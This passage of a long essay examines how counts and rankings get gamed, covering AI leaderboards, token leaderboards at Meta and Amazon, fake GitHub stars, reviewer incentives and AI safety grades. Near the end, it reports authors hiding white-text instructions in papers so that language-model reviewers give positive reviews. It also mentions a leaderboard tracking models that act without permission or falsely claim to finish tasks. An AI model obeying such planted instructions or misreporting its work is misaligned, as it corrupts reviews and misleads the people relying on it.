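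The operators therefore depend partly on developers whose models they rank. They might hesitate to impose a rule that large customers dislike, such as publishing every private score. But customers pay for the evaluations because people trust them, so open favouritism would be bad for business. In late November 2026, the ten leading text models all came from Google, Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI and xAI also worked with the company, so this is evidence that it does not simply sell places, but it does not rule out smaller favours.

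Developers also have more rankings to choose from. In late November, Google led the table for text and Anthropic led the table for building web pages. OpenAI had led the table for generating images in August. In October, the Arena added a table for problems such as acting without permission and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Rivals publish their own rankings, including Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, where models from OpenAI and Google tied for first in early 2026. More companies can now claim to be first at something, and a company can also select its results by citing only the leaderboard where it ranks highest.

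### What developers want from a high rank

Records from the Arena show how many variants a company tested and when it released a model, but not why. Engineers might want to beat their rivals, the sales department might want a ranking to advertise, and the product team might want to know which variant people prefer. Any of these motives could lead a company to test ten variants and release the most popular one.

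Companies pay for private evaluations, which suggests that they value the feedback as well as the public rank. But they may use that feedback to raise their rank later. Internal records would be more informative, particularly where Arena voters preferred one variant and the company's own tests favoured another. If a company repeatedly released the variant voters preferred, even though it did worse on the company's own accuracy tests, the public score probably influenced the decision.

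Developers' wish for status is hard to separate from their wish for revenue. To help distinguish them, the Arena could show some randomly chosen scores only to other developers for the first three months. If companies tested just as many variants for these private rankings, competition for customers would be a less likely reason for the testing, though they might still be trying to improve the product. If they tested far fewer, publicity would seem to matter more to them than the respect of other developers.

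## Status counts among software developers: tokens, stars and badges

Like AI companies on public leaderboards, engineers inside technology companies have competed on counts. In 2026 several companies ranked staff by how much they used AI tools. GitHub, a website where developers share code, displays stars and badges that anyone can compare. Many of these developers write ordinary software rather than AI systems, but their managers have the same problem as people who employ raters, because activity is much easier to count than good work.

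Most of what outsiders know about the staff rankings comes from journalists, who relied on leaked figures and anonymous employees. Their reports can show that people gamed a count and how they did it, but not how common gaming was, because people who ignored a ranking rarely make the news. Judging whether a ranking did more good than harm would require a comparison with similar staff who had no ranking, which these reports can't provide.

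### Why companies counted tokens

A token is a fragment of text, about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate, that a language model reads or writes. A question of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens. Coding agents, which can write and test software for hours with little supervision, use far more. In a *New York Times* column that Deccan Herald reprinted in March 2026, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, estimated that one agent running all week uses 700 million tokens.

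AI companies record token use for billing, so employers could easily get a count for each engineer. Some executives took a high count to mean that an engineer had learned to direct several agents at once. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent as much as his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). But that engineer may already have been exceptional before he had any agents.

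### Claudeonomics at Meta

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It listed the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". The news site The Information reported on the leaderboard on 6 April 2026, and it was gone within two days.

According to a note on the page, it was taken down because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta said that the employee had taken the page down without being asked. Gergely Orosz, in the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, attributed the decision to Meta and suspected that the company had noticed the waste. Meta continued to count its software engineers' tokens on a separate, official dashboard.

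Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user's figure was 281 billion, but reports disagree about whether it covers one day or all 30. Vucense calls it a daily figure but then divides it into about 9.4 billion a day, while SemiAnalysis treats it as the 30-day total. The 30-day reading is almost certainly right. At Erdil's rate, using 281 billion tokens in 30 days would take about 94 agents running without a break, whereas using that many every day would take about 2,800. Daily use at that level would also mean that one person accounted for 14% of the company's total.

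The costs are less certain. At $5 per million tokens, Munis estimates the top user's bill at $1.4 million. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* quotes a cost in the "hundreds or thousands of dollars", which is far too low at that price. Orosz estimates that the whole company's use would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens, but thinks discounts could have cut this to somewhat over $100 million. None of these estimates separates wasted tokens from useful ones.

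Some employees left agents working for hours to raise their totals, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Engineers told Orosz that people near the top produced throwaway work, which colleagues could see by reading their prompts. One engineer also linked some service failures to careless AI-generated code, which would mean the competition harmed Meta's services as well as adding to its spending on tokens.

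Another engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity because records of people working with agents could help train its next coding model. If so, this would be what Kerr calls hypocrisy, in which an organisation gets the behaviour it really wants. But an employee built the leaderboard, and Orosz's source offered no evidence that management had planned it.

### KiroRank at Amazon

A group of Amazon employees built KiroRank, which ranked colleagues by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Staff could earn badges that appeared beside their names in Amazon's internal directory, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026).

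On 12 May 2026, Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* reported that staff were giving agents unnecessary tasks through another internal tool, MeshClaw. Amazon shut down KiroRank on 29 May, according to Lichtenberg's *‘We may be flying blind’* (2026).

Amazon said in its internal announcement that KiroRank had met its aim of making people aware of what AI could do. A spokesperson called it a trial version, not "a formal or approved tool". Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the company had closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, partly confirmed this, telling staff that its creators had good intentions but that padded token use had raised costs, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

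Both explanations may be true, since a ranking can introduce people to a tool and later cause waste. The claim of success is hard to check because pointless tasks also make adoption look higher. KiroRank's informal origin may not have reassured staff much, because Amazon officially wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

### Who wanted to be first, and who was afraid of being last

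Employees inflated their counts for several reasons, sometimes more than one at a time. One Amazon employee started inflating theirs after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. The employee also called automating prompts "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but that several employees worried managers watched it anyway. In The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, one employee says managers look at the figures and some colleagues are very competitive about them.

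How far people inflate their counts suggests why they do it. Someone who wants status should aim for the top, while someone who fears a bad appraisal can stop once they are safely above the bottom. Orosz describes one tool at Salesforce that showed engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 a month on two coding products, and another that showed what each colleague had spent. Many engineers aimed for slightly above-average spending and used enough tokens to reach it.

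A Microsoft engineer told Orosz that they inflated their AI use to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", and had no interest in reaching the leaderboard. They asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, which was slower than reading it, and had the agent build features they planned to throw away. This resembles a case Immorlica and colleagues modelled, in which people mainly want to avoid the lowest class.

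Engineers acting out of fear can still push the count up without limit. If every engineer aimed for 5% above the previous month's average, and none wanted to be first, an average of $170 would still rise to about $305 within a year.

At Meta, the top user consumed about 400 times as many tokens as the average employee, far more than anyone would need to avoid being noticed for low use. Status is a more likely motive, although some of the use may have been real work. Meta had also told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, so even its heaviest users may have been thinking of their performance reviews.

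### Checking what the tokens bought

Shopify, an e-commerce software company, had a token leaderboard in 2025, and Orosz thinks it worked well. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, looked into what the heaviest users were doing. The company cut off access when someone's daily spending jumped, but let the person restore it if the spending was deliberate. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

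These checks make idle agents embarrassing and easier to catch. But Orosz's account comes from Thawar, who had a reason to present the scheme favourably. Thawar also found that engineers whose tokens were unusually expensive often had interesting work to show. Expensive tokens would probably become a less reliable sign of interesting work if Shopify rewarded them, because engineers could choose more expensive models.

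Amazon still sees some value in token counts. In October 2026, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo from senior engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls such measures "deeply flawed" but says they correlate well with the results that matter. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo considers them appropriate, with care, when engineers think about their careers and their organisations' performance. The memo doesn't say whether managers use them in formal reviews. In June, Amazon had told *Fortune* that it discouraged using token counts to measure developers' productivity.

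Token counts may stop predicting output once people have a reason to raise them. Suppose that five keen engineers each use 100 million tokens a month and finish 12 features, while five others each use 10 million and finish 8. Token use then predicts output well. If the second group leaves agents running overnight to reach 100 million each, the company still gets 100 features a month, but total use rises from 550 million tokens to 1 billion, and the count no longer distinguishes the two groups.

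The memo advises managers to check whether delivery has risen to match AI use at the 90th percentile, which could expose idle agents. At the 10th percentile, it advises them to find out why teams are not using AI effectively. The second check gives people near the bottom a reason to pad their counts, but the memo lets them instead document why the tools do not help their work.

### From tokens to deployments

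Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", according to several reports, but their descriptions differ. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* describes it as a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The Miami Herald describes it as a measure of AI-assisted code that customers or colleagues end up using.

The idea predates KiroRank's closure. In a talk at *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Eva Knight and Bethany Otto of Amazon's cloud division described normalised deployments as a unit for measuring software delivery. They paired it with counts of serious faults so that teams could not look better just by releasing more. HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* defines a related measure more specifically, as the number of features deployed per sprint (a short fixed work period) relative to a team's past rate. None of these descriptions includes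 a full formula.

A deployment is harder to fake than a token because someone has to put working code into use. Still, there are several plausible ways to game it:

- A team that used to release four changes per sprint could split each into three. Its count would triple without any new features.
- A team could choose small, safe changes and put off a difficult repair.
- If Amazon compares teams with their own past, a team could work slowly while the company sets the baseline.
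- If only AI-assisted code counts, engineers could have an agent rewrite a few lines of code they had already finished.

Counting serious faults would discourage careless releases but would not catch pointless ones that do no harm. Teams might also report a serious fault as a minor one. Amazon expected at least 25 retail teams to increase their output tenfold in 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026). A target that ambitious would tempt teams to split changes into several deployments. In the several-task model, a better measure reduces the problem only if it also covers the parts of the job that people would otherwise neglect, and a count of deployments still leaves out how easy the code will be to maintain in two years.

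### Stars for sale on GitHub

GitHub users can star a repository (a project's collection of code) to bookmark it or show appreciation. Developers use star counts to choose software, and some investors use them to judge start-ups. People can buy stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, or trade them with other users.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. The first was an account that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. The second was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the group's stars reaching each repository within 30 days. Sellers of fake stars find the second pattern hard to avoid because they promise fast delivery.

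The researchers found about 6 million suspicious stars. Some went to popular projects that had probably not bought any, since fake accounts may star well-known repositories to look normal. So they kept only repositories where suspicious stars made up more than half of a month's total, numbered more than 50 that month, and exceeded 10% of all stars the repository had ever received. This left 3.81 million stars and 18,617 repositories. In July 2024, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had apparently run a fake-star campaign.

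By January 2025, about 90% of these repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The method also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. Both results suggest the method mostly finds bad repositories, but neither proves that a particular project bought stars. He et al. accept that some flagged projects may be innocent, and they avoid naming projects unless they are obviously malicious.

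Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably disguised malware. The researchers also examined nearly 600 that were still online, of which about 23% were spam or phishing and 17% concerned AI, including many start-up products and code for academic papers.

The study does not measure how much developers care about status, because the malware distributors wanted victims and a start-up may want investment. The fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability.

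### Badges whose rules GitHub did not publish

In June 2022 GitHub began awarding badges for activities such as having proposed changes accepted. Unlike Stack Overflow, GitHub did not publish the rules for its badges, perhaps to stop people from working towards them, but users soon compiled unofficial lists.

Some of the badges reward questionable behaviour. Developers earn YOLO by adding a proposed change to a project without a review, and Quickdraw by closing a problem report or proposed change within five minutes of opening it. Someone could earn Quickdraw by reporting a problem that does not exist and closing the report immediately.

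Calefato, Quaranta and Lanubile (2024), in *A lot of talk and a badge*, followed 6,022 developers during 2022 and found that 1,324 had the YOLO badge, which GitHub gives for merging a pull request without review. These developers might have skipped the review anyway, as project leaders often approve their own changes.

The researchers compared developers who earned a badge with those who did not, before and after the badges launched. They found an effect only for Starstruck, which rewards owning a repository with many stars. Its holders had about 18% more followers than expected, but their projects may have been attracting attention for other reasons. The comparison left out Quickdraw and the badge for accepted changes because earners and non-earners were already following different trends before the launch. These two badges were among the easiest to work towards, and the comparison can't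 show whether people chased them.

The researchers also surveyed 54 developers and read 312 discussions on GitHub's forum. Many people liked the idea of badges but thought these ones had no clear purpose and showed little about ability. The share of the sample displaying at least one of the new badges fell from 86% in July to 74% in November, as more people hid their badges or made their profiles private.

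The evidence is clearer that an earlier GitHub counter changed behaviour. Until May 2016, developers' profiles showed how many days in a row they had contributed. Moldon and colleagues, cited by Calefato and colleagues, found that long streaks became less common after GitHub removed the counter. Some developers had probably been contributing on extra days to keep their streaks going.

### Hacktoberfest's free T-shirts

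Hacktoberfest is an annual event that encourages people to contribute to open-source software. In October 2020 its organiser, the cloud company DigitalOcean, offered a free T-shirt to people who submitted four pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Pull requests to almost any public project on GitHub could count.

The people who maintain such projects, often unpaid volunteers, soon received large numbers of trivial proposals, such as adding a word to a project's introductory page. Each proposal took a minute or two to submit, but a maintainer had to read and close it. Some participants may have been beginners who thought they were helping.

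DigitalOcean changed the rules within days. A contribution now counted towards a T-shirt only if the project had opted in and a maintainer had accepted it. Participants could still propose trivial changes.

### Who pays for one more

The five schemes differ in who pays when somebody adds one more to the count.

| Scheme | What counted | Cost of one more to the person | Cost to others | Who checked | How soon it changed |
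|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudeonomics | Tokens used | Almost none | Meta paid for the computing | Colleagues could read the prompts | Gone two days after the first press report |
| KiroRank | Activity on Kiro | Almost none | Amazon paid for the computing | No routine check reported | Closed 17 days after reports of tokenmaxxing at Amazon |
| GitHub stars | Stars from other accounts | A payment or a trade | Misled users, and sometimes malware | GitHub removed some accounts and repositories | Still in use |
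| GitHub badges | Accepted changes, stars and other activity | From a few minutes to years of work | Usually little, sometimes reviewers' time | GitHub's software, and maintainers for accepted changes | No major change during 2022 |
| Hacktoberfest 2020 | Pull requests | A minute or two | Maintainers' time | Maintainers, after the proposals arrived | New rules within days |

Amazon paid for the waste and could close the ranking itself. Maintainers affected by Hacktoberfest could not change its rules, so they had to complain publicly until DigitalOcean changed them. People misled by fake stars are in a weaker position because they may never find out, and honest stars are still useful enough for GitHub to keep the count.

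The opt-in rule let the people who bore the burden refuse it. A company could do something similar with tokens by charging them to each team's budget, so that an engineer who left agents idling would use up money their colleagues needed. Some teams might then use AI less than they should, but they would have a reason to check what their tokens were used for.

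## What raters and researchers say moves them, and the case of peer review

A few engineers told journalists why they inflated their token counts. Hundreds of people have answered similar questions in surveys, but surveys record only the motives people recognise in themselves and are willing to admit.

### Data workers on their reasons

*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), by the consultancy Oxford Economics, reports an October 2025 survey of 914 people in the United States who label data through Scale AI's platform Outlier. It shows how many agreed that each reason had drawn them to the work.

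| Reason | Agreed | Agreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Additional income | 94% | 75% |
| Setting their own hours | 93% | 69% |
| Flexibility around other commitments | 91% | 74% |
| Passion for or interest in the AI industry | 69% | 35% |
| Professional development | 58% | 26% |

Respondents could agree with every reason, so the second column separates the reasons better than the first. Interest in AI seems to be a real but secondary motive for many respondents. The list left out thanks, rank and the wish to do good, so the figures can't show how much those matter. Scale AI helped prepare the questions, and it benefits if annotators appear content.

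*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes people in a worse position. Researchers surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Respondents still valued working remotely and choosing their hours. Some could not take an ordinary job because of illness, disability or caring for relatives.

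The union recruited through social media and workers' networks. The organisers also told people, in the introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support efforts "to build worker power". This probably attracted workers with grievances. Both surveys found that flexibility was important, and this finding is more credible than either survey's overall picture because a company and a union have opposite reasons to shape the results.

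The union's survey also suggests a difficulty with appeals to purpose. Of the respondents, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 74% worried that AI would spread disinformation. A message about building helpful AI might annoy these workers, but a specific explanation of how their labels prevent harm might persuade some. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, a problem that better motivation would not fix.

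Small surveys can overstate how much annotators enjoy their work. All 11 annotators who answered a survey for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI models that judge other models' answers, said they enjoyed the work. If a quarter of a large workforce disliked the job, there would still be about a 4% chance that 11 randomly chosen workers would all report enjoying it. The 11 also chose to answer, so their views may differ from those of annotators who didn't. Even if they did enjoy the work, they may have taken it only for the money.

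Volunteers have less reason to mention income, and most of the Stack Overflow users in the earlier survey named learning as a reason.

### Why people join and why they take care

Oxford Economics asked what had drawn people to the work, but a rater may join for the money and read every answer closely out of professional pride. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) developed a questionnaire that comes closer to measuring what makes workers careful. Workers rate possible answers to the question "Why do you or would you put efforts into doing CrowdFlower tasks?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers cover money, other people's expectations, career goals, enjoyment and the view that the work is pointless.

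Even a well-worded question relies on people knowing their own motives. Someone who would stop voting without a badge may sincerely believe they vote to help others. People also tend to give answers that make them look good. For example, a worker who hopes for more projects may tell a platform they are passionate about AI.

Choices that cost people money are harder to fake. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared several job offers made to the same biologists. The employers differed in how much they let their researchers publish and take part in academic science.

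Comparing job offers made to the same person removes a serious distortion caused by differences in ability between candidates. Suppose a strong candidate can earn $120,000 in a job that allows publishing and $130,000 in one that does not, while a weaker candidate can earn $90,000 and $100,000 in the same two kinds of job. If the strong candidate takes the job with publishing and the weaker one takes the other, salary records show $120,000 with publishing and $100,000 without. Freedom to publish then seems to raise pay by $20,000, although it lowers what each candidate can earn by $10,000.

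Stern found that the biologists accepted lower pay to do science. They may have enjoyed research, wanted the respect of other scientists, or expected publications to help them get a better job later, and the pay gap doesn't separate these motives. It was also measured among biologists more than twenty years ago, and the amount of pay AI researchers would give up to publish could be quite different.

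A data company could run a similar test with raters. It could offer each rater a choice between two equally difficult projects, one of which pays slightly less but publicly credits raters in the finished dataset, and vary the pay gap at random. The raters' choices would show roughly how much the credit was worth to them.

### Reviewing for little but recognition

AI researchers also do rating work when they review papers for conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CVPR, where acceptance is about as prestigious as publication in a good journal. Reviewers are usually unpaid, and authors don't learn their names.

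Submissions to NeurIPS rose 38% in a year, from 15,671 in 2024 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026). In 2024, each senior area chair, who oversees reviewers and helps make final decisions, was responsible for about 80 papers.

Conferences have responded by requiring authors to review. EMNLP 2025, a conference on natural language processing, required every eligible author to be available to review, with few exceptions. Some of these authors knew little about the papers they received, and many had to review while defending their own submissions. Zhong argues that people forced to review do the minimum that keeps their own papers safe.

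It is less certain that reviews have become worse. In *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) believe they have, but accept that there is little direct evidence. Authors with rejected papers complain more than those with accepted ones, and complaints were also common before the latest growth. In *A Community's Perspective on the Status and Future of Peer Review*, Prechelt, Graziotin and Méndez Fernández (2017) surveyed 241 authors and reviewers from a leading software engineering conference in 2016. Respondents thought only a third of reviews were good and another third were useless or misleading.

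Many researchers say they would review more if they were recognized for it. Prechelt and colleagues found support for giving reviewers proof of good reviewing that they could show to others. They also cite Warne's survey of about 3,000 researchers, in which he asked whether they would spend more time reviewing if it counted as a measurable research activity. The average answer was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But agreeing didn't commit anyone to reviewing more, and most researchers would like credit for work they already do.

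*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports an experiment that randomly divided 1,500 reviewers at an economics journal into four groups. One group had six weeks to submit a review, another had four weeks, and a third had four weeks and would earn $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each reviewer took.

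Publicity made reviewers faster, though by less than the shorter deadline or the cash did. It worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to the other two measures. Review quality hardly changed in any group. These reviewers could apparently work faster without being less careful, perhaps because papers had sat unread for much of the delay. A conference reviewer with five papers and a fixed deadline may not have that spare time.

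### Badges for the top 10% and 30%

Kim and colleagues examined 14 major AI conferences and found that ten published the names of outstanding reviewers in 2024. They think few people notice these lists, and propose giving the top 10% and top 30% of reviewers digital badges that would appear on their academic profiles. Conferences could also use the badges to choose area chairs.

Authors' ratings would help to decide who earns a badge. This creates an obvious problem, because authors tend to rate a review as more helpful when it recommends acceptance. Kim and colleagues would therefore release each review in two parts:

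1. Authors first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions. They rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and how constructive the questions are.
2. Once they have submitted these ratings, they see the weaknesses and the overall score. They can no longer change their ratings.

The conference would also give authors a review written by a language model, labelled as such. Authors could compare it with the other reviews and report any that a model seemed to have written.

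Kim and colleagues foresee several ways to game the scheme. Reviewers might pad the list of strengths, especially since authors in a NeurIPS experiment rated longer reviews higher even when they contained the same information. A length limit would limit the padding. Reviewers might also become too lenient, so badges should depend on thoroughness and on finding important problems. Authors might falsely accuse a critical reviewer of using a language model, so they would have to justify the accusation to the area chair.

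The second safeguard fits poorly with the rest of the scheme. Authors rate a reviewer before they see the weaknesses, so their ratings cannot reward finding important problems. Zhong similarly objects that a review's quality depends largely on whether its criticisms are sound. Under these rules, a reviewer could write a perceptive summary, earn a high rating and then reject the paper with one vague sentence. Area chairs could rate the criticisms, but they already have too much to read.

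Luck would also decide many of the badges. Suppose that reviewers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale, and the error in each author's rating has a standard deviation of 1. If every reviewer handles four papers, only about half of those who win the top 10% badge belong in the top 10%. With 16 papers each, the share rises to about two thirds. A badge based on several conferences would therefore be a more reliable sign of a reviewer's quality than a badge based on one.

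Kim and colleagues also suggest a reviewer impact score, which would credit reviewers for the later influence of the papers they reviewed. They hope it would encourage people to identify good research. But a reviewer could raise the score by asking to review papers on fashionable topics, and a careful review that kept a flawed paper out of the conference might earn no credit.

Their evidence that badges work comes partly from education, where students who could earn badges took part more and wrote richer comments. They recommend trying the scheme first in a workshop or a small conference track.

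### A currency for reviewing

Zhong thinks badges are too weak a reward, and compares them to the ones GitHub gives developers. He proposes "OpenReview Points", named after the website that many AI conferences use to manage reviews. Researchers would earn points for useful work and spend them on privileges. The following values are only his illustrations.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Complete a standard review | +1 |
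| Complete an emergency review | +2 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | +3 |
| Opt out of a review duty | −5 |
| Free a co-author from reviewing | −10 |
| Submit a paper | −10, refundable |
| Request an extra expert reviewer | −50 |
| Attend a conference free | −100 |

Authors would get the submission fee back if the conference accepted their paper or considered it a fair attempt. The fee should discourage people from submitting unfinished work just to get comments. Some evidence supports using reviews to decide refunds. NeurIPS has twice given a random tenth of its papers to two separate groups of reviewers, and the groups agreed most often on clear rejections.

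The point values would need work. A reviewer who completed five reviews at each conference and was always named outstanding would earn eight points per conference, and would need 13 conferences to attend one free. ICML 2026 already gave free registration to the top quarter of its reviewers. Zhong suggests setting the values according to how many free places a conference can afford.

People would try to farm points, for example by submitting many careless reviews or paying somebody else to write them. Zhong lists four defences. Conferences could reserve certain actions for particular people, such as a paper's lead authors, and limit how often anyone may take an action. They could also require more points each time someone uses the same privilege. Other reviewers and the area chair could vote to deduct points for a bad review or award them for an excellent one.

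Zhong would also forbid people to sell points or give them away. A similar token system for journals, by Francia and colleagues, would let a mentor supply a newcomer's tokens, which could encourage researchers to offer authorship in return for tokens. Under Zhong's system, two friends could still move points between them if reviewers can choose which extra reviews to take on, because the 50 points an author spends on an extra reviewer go to whoever takes the job. Assigning these jobs at random among qualified reviewers would make that much harder.

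The votes may cause more trouble. To limit unfair penalties, Zhong would require nearly all the other reviewers to agree and the area chair to confirm, and would allow appeals. But the other reviewers are most likely to agree when the reviewer they are judging is the only one who disagrees with them about the paper. If disagreeing alone can lose a reviewer points, reviewers have a reason to guess what the others think, just as players of the ESP game guessed each other's labels. The conference could reduce this risk by having people outside the discussion judge the disputed review.

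Zhong offers no trial data and argues that organisers cannot rerun a conference under different rules. Organisers could still compare groups within one conference, as NeurIPS did with its papers. For example, they could let a random half of reviewers earn points towards free registration and keep the other half under the existing rules. Judges could then rate a sample of the reviews without knowing which group wrote them.

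### Penalties that conferences have tried

CVPR 2025 rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had been highly irresponsible reviewers. Some had abandoned their reviews, and others had submitted extremely poor ones, including some generated by language models.

ICML 2026 used hidden watermarks to catch reviewers who broke a ban on language models. According to Zhong, the organisers flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected about 2% of submissions over such violations. He expects this method to catch fewer reviewers as they learn about it.

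These penalties reached people who cared more about their own papers than about reviewing. But the penalties were not randomly assigned, and the number of people caught does not show whether other reviewers became more careful. Putting a reviewer's own paper at risk is too harsh for minor carelessness, so such penalties do not cover a reviewer who skims a paper and asks for "more experiments".

Some conferences limit how many papers one person may submit, but Zhong doubts that this helps much. At ICLR 2025, one researcher was an author on 42 papers, but nobody was first author on more than seven. Under a strict limit, teams could remove a minor contributor's name and submit the paper anyway. This would make author lists more accurate without reducing reviewers' work.

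### Collusion rings and hidden instructions

Authors can also game reviews. In *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021), the computer scientist Michael Littman describes groups of authors who tell each other which papers they have submitted. Members hide their connections, ask to review each other's papers and praise them. This works because many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review.

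One dishonest review could be enough to get a paper accepted. If two honest reviewers give it 5 out of 10 and the author's friend gives it 9, the average rises from 5 to 6.3. Littman reports cases of collusion rings but cannot say how common they are.

Bids alone may not reveal a collusion ring. In *On the Detection of Reviewer–Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding*, Jecmen and colleagues simulated rings using realistic bidding data. In one dataset, colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of each other's papers without being caught by the detection algorithms. Honest specialists in a small field also bid for each other's work, so a suspicious pattern can be innocent.

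Conferences can make collusion less reliable by partly randomizing which reviewers get which papers. If no reviewer has more than a 50% chance of receiving any particular paper, and the assignments are independent, two colluders will both get each other's papers at most a quarter of the time. The drawback is that a paper will sometimes go to someone other than its best-qualified reviewer.

A newer trick targets reviewers who have a language model do their reviewing. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions, such as to give only a positive review. Authors had written them in white text or tiny letters that human readers would miss but a language model given the file could still read.

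A hidden instruction to praise a paper works only if the reviewer uses a language model. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers, but an instruction to mention a harmless code word would have caught them too, without benefiting the author. The organisers of ICML 2025 called such attempts to obtain a favourable review misconduct. Invisible text is fairly easy to find by searching submitted files, but authors may find subtler ways to influence a model, and a reviewer who secretly uses one is unlikely to report the problem.

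### Would more prestige help AI safety research?

Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, disagree about how much prestige their work should carry. Both sides rely on opinion, much of it from online forums.

Some supporters of AI safety want safety research to have higher status than work that makes AI more capable, so that able people will choose it even if it pays less. *AI safety undervalues founders* makes a related case for growing the field quickly and holding contests that reward new ideas. It argues that most smart people are still outside the field, and that grant-makers and training programmes can keep standards high by being selective.

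Kabir Kumar criticises the pursuit of prestige in *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field*. A reader asked whether he meant that people soften their opinions to please outsiders, or that they choose research that impresses colleagues over dull but useful work such as lobbying. Kumar's main concern was that programmes recruit people who look good on paper instead of those most likely to solve the problem, though he later thought this might be less common than he had believed.

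Other critics accept status within the field but worry about fame outside it, since outsiders may reward whatever looks most impressive. Their opponents point out that AI research in general became very prestigious without slowing down. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because tests can usually show that a model is more capable, while a method for preventing a future disaster may never be tested.

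Much of the dispute depends on whether experts can recognise useful safety research. This may be harder where researchers publish their own work without formal review, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. Suppose 100 people apply for grants and 40 would do useful work. If the grant-makers approve 80% of those 40 and 30% of the other 60, they fund 50 people, 32 of whom would do useful work.

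Now suppose that prestige attracts another 200 applicants, of whom only 40 would do useful work. The same judges would approve 130 people in total, including 64 useful ones. If everyone they approve is funded, the field gains twice as many useful researchers, although their share of those funded falls from 64% to 49%. But if the money still covers only 50 people and the judges choose among the 130 at random, they will fund about 25 useful people, down from 32.

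## Safety grades and public pledges by AI companies

Companies can also seek moral credit, for instance by publishing a safety policy, answering a survey or signing a pledge. Outsiders usually can't watch a company test its models or see who has the power to stop a release, so organisations that grade AI companies on safety rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

### How a grade is supposed to work

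Graders choose criteria, such as whether outside experts test a model before release, then collect evidence and publish a score. The score can change a company's conduct only if people the company depends on react to it. Journalists might report a low grade, customers might choose another supplier, engineers might turn down a job, and governments might write the criteria into law.

People notice the grades given to AI companies, but that doesn't show that companies behave more safely because of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered one set of grades and named the four companies that had not answered the graders' survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* described the same grades as more useful for judging how a supplier is run than for ranking its products. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency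 Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), that index, first published in 2023, influenced the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators. The table shows how Anthropic's grades changed between the two editions.

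| Domain | Indicators in 2026 | Example of an indicator | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside experts test models before release | B | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Models do well on safety benchmarks | C+ | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds trigger set responses | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | The company has a credible plan for controlling far more capable AI | D | D+ |
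| Governance and accountability | 4 | Staff can safely report concerns | B− | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | The company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | A− | B+ |

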